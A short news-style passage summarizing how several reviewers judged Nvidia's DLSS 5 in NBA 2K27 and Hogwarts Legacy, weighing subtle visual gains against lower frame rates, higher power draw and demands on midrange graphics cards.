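Reviewers mostly agree that DLSS 5 improves *NBA 2K27*, but not on how much that matters. HotHardware, judging by Nvidia's screenshots, saw an improvement in nearly every part of one player's image. Engadget found the effect almost too subtle for most players to notice and not worth the lower frame rate and higher power draw. Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy looks surprisingly subtle* describes a similarly slight effect in that game. The tester at Tom's Guide thought DLSS 5 worked very well in photorealistic games but looked odd in stylized ones.

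A milder effect addresses some of the complaints about altered faces, but it probably doesn't reduce the computation DLSS 5 needs, since the network still has to process every pixel. An RTX 5090 has enough power to spare for a small visual improvement. Players with midrange cards may have to choose between better-looking skin and a responsive game.
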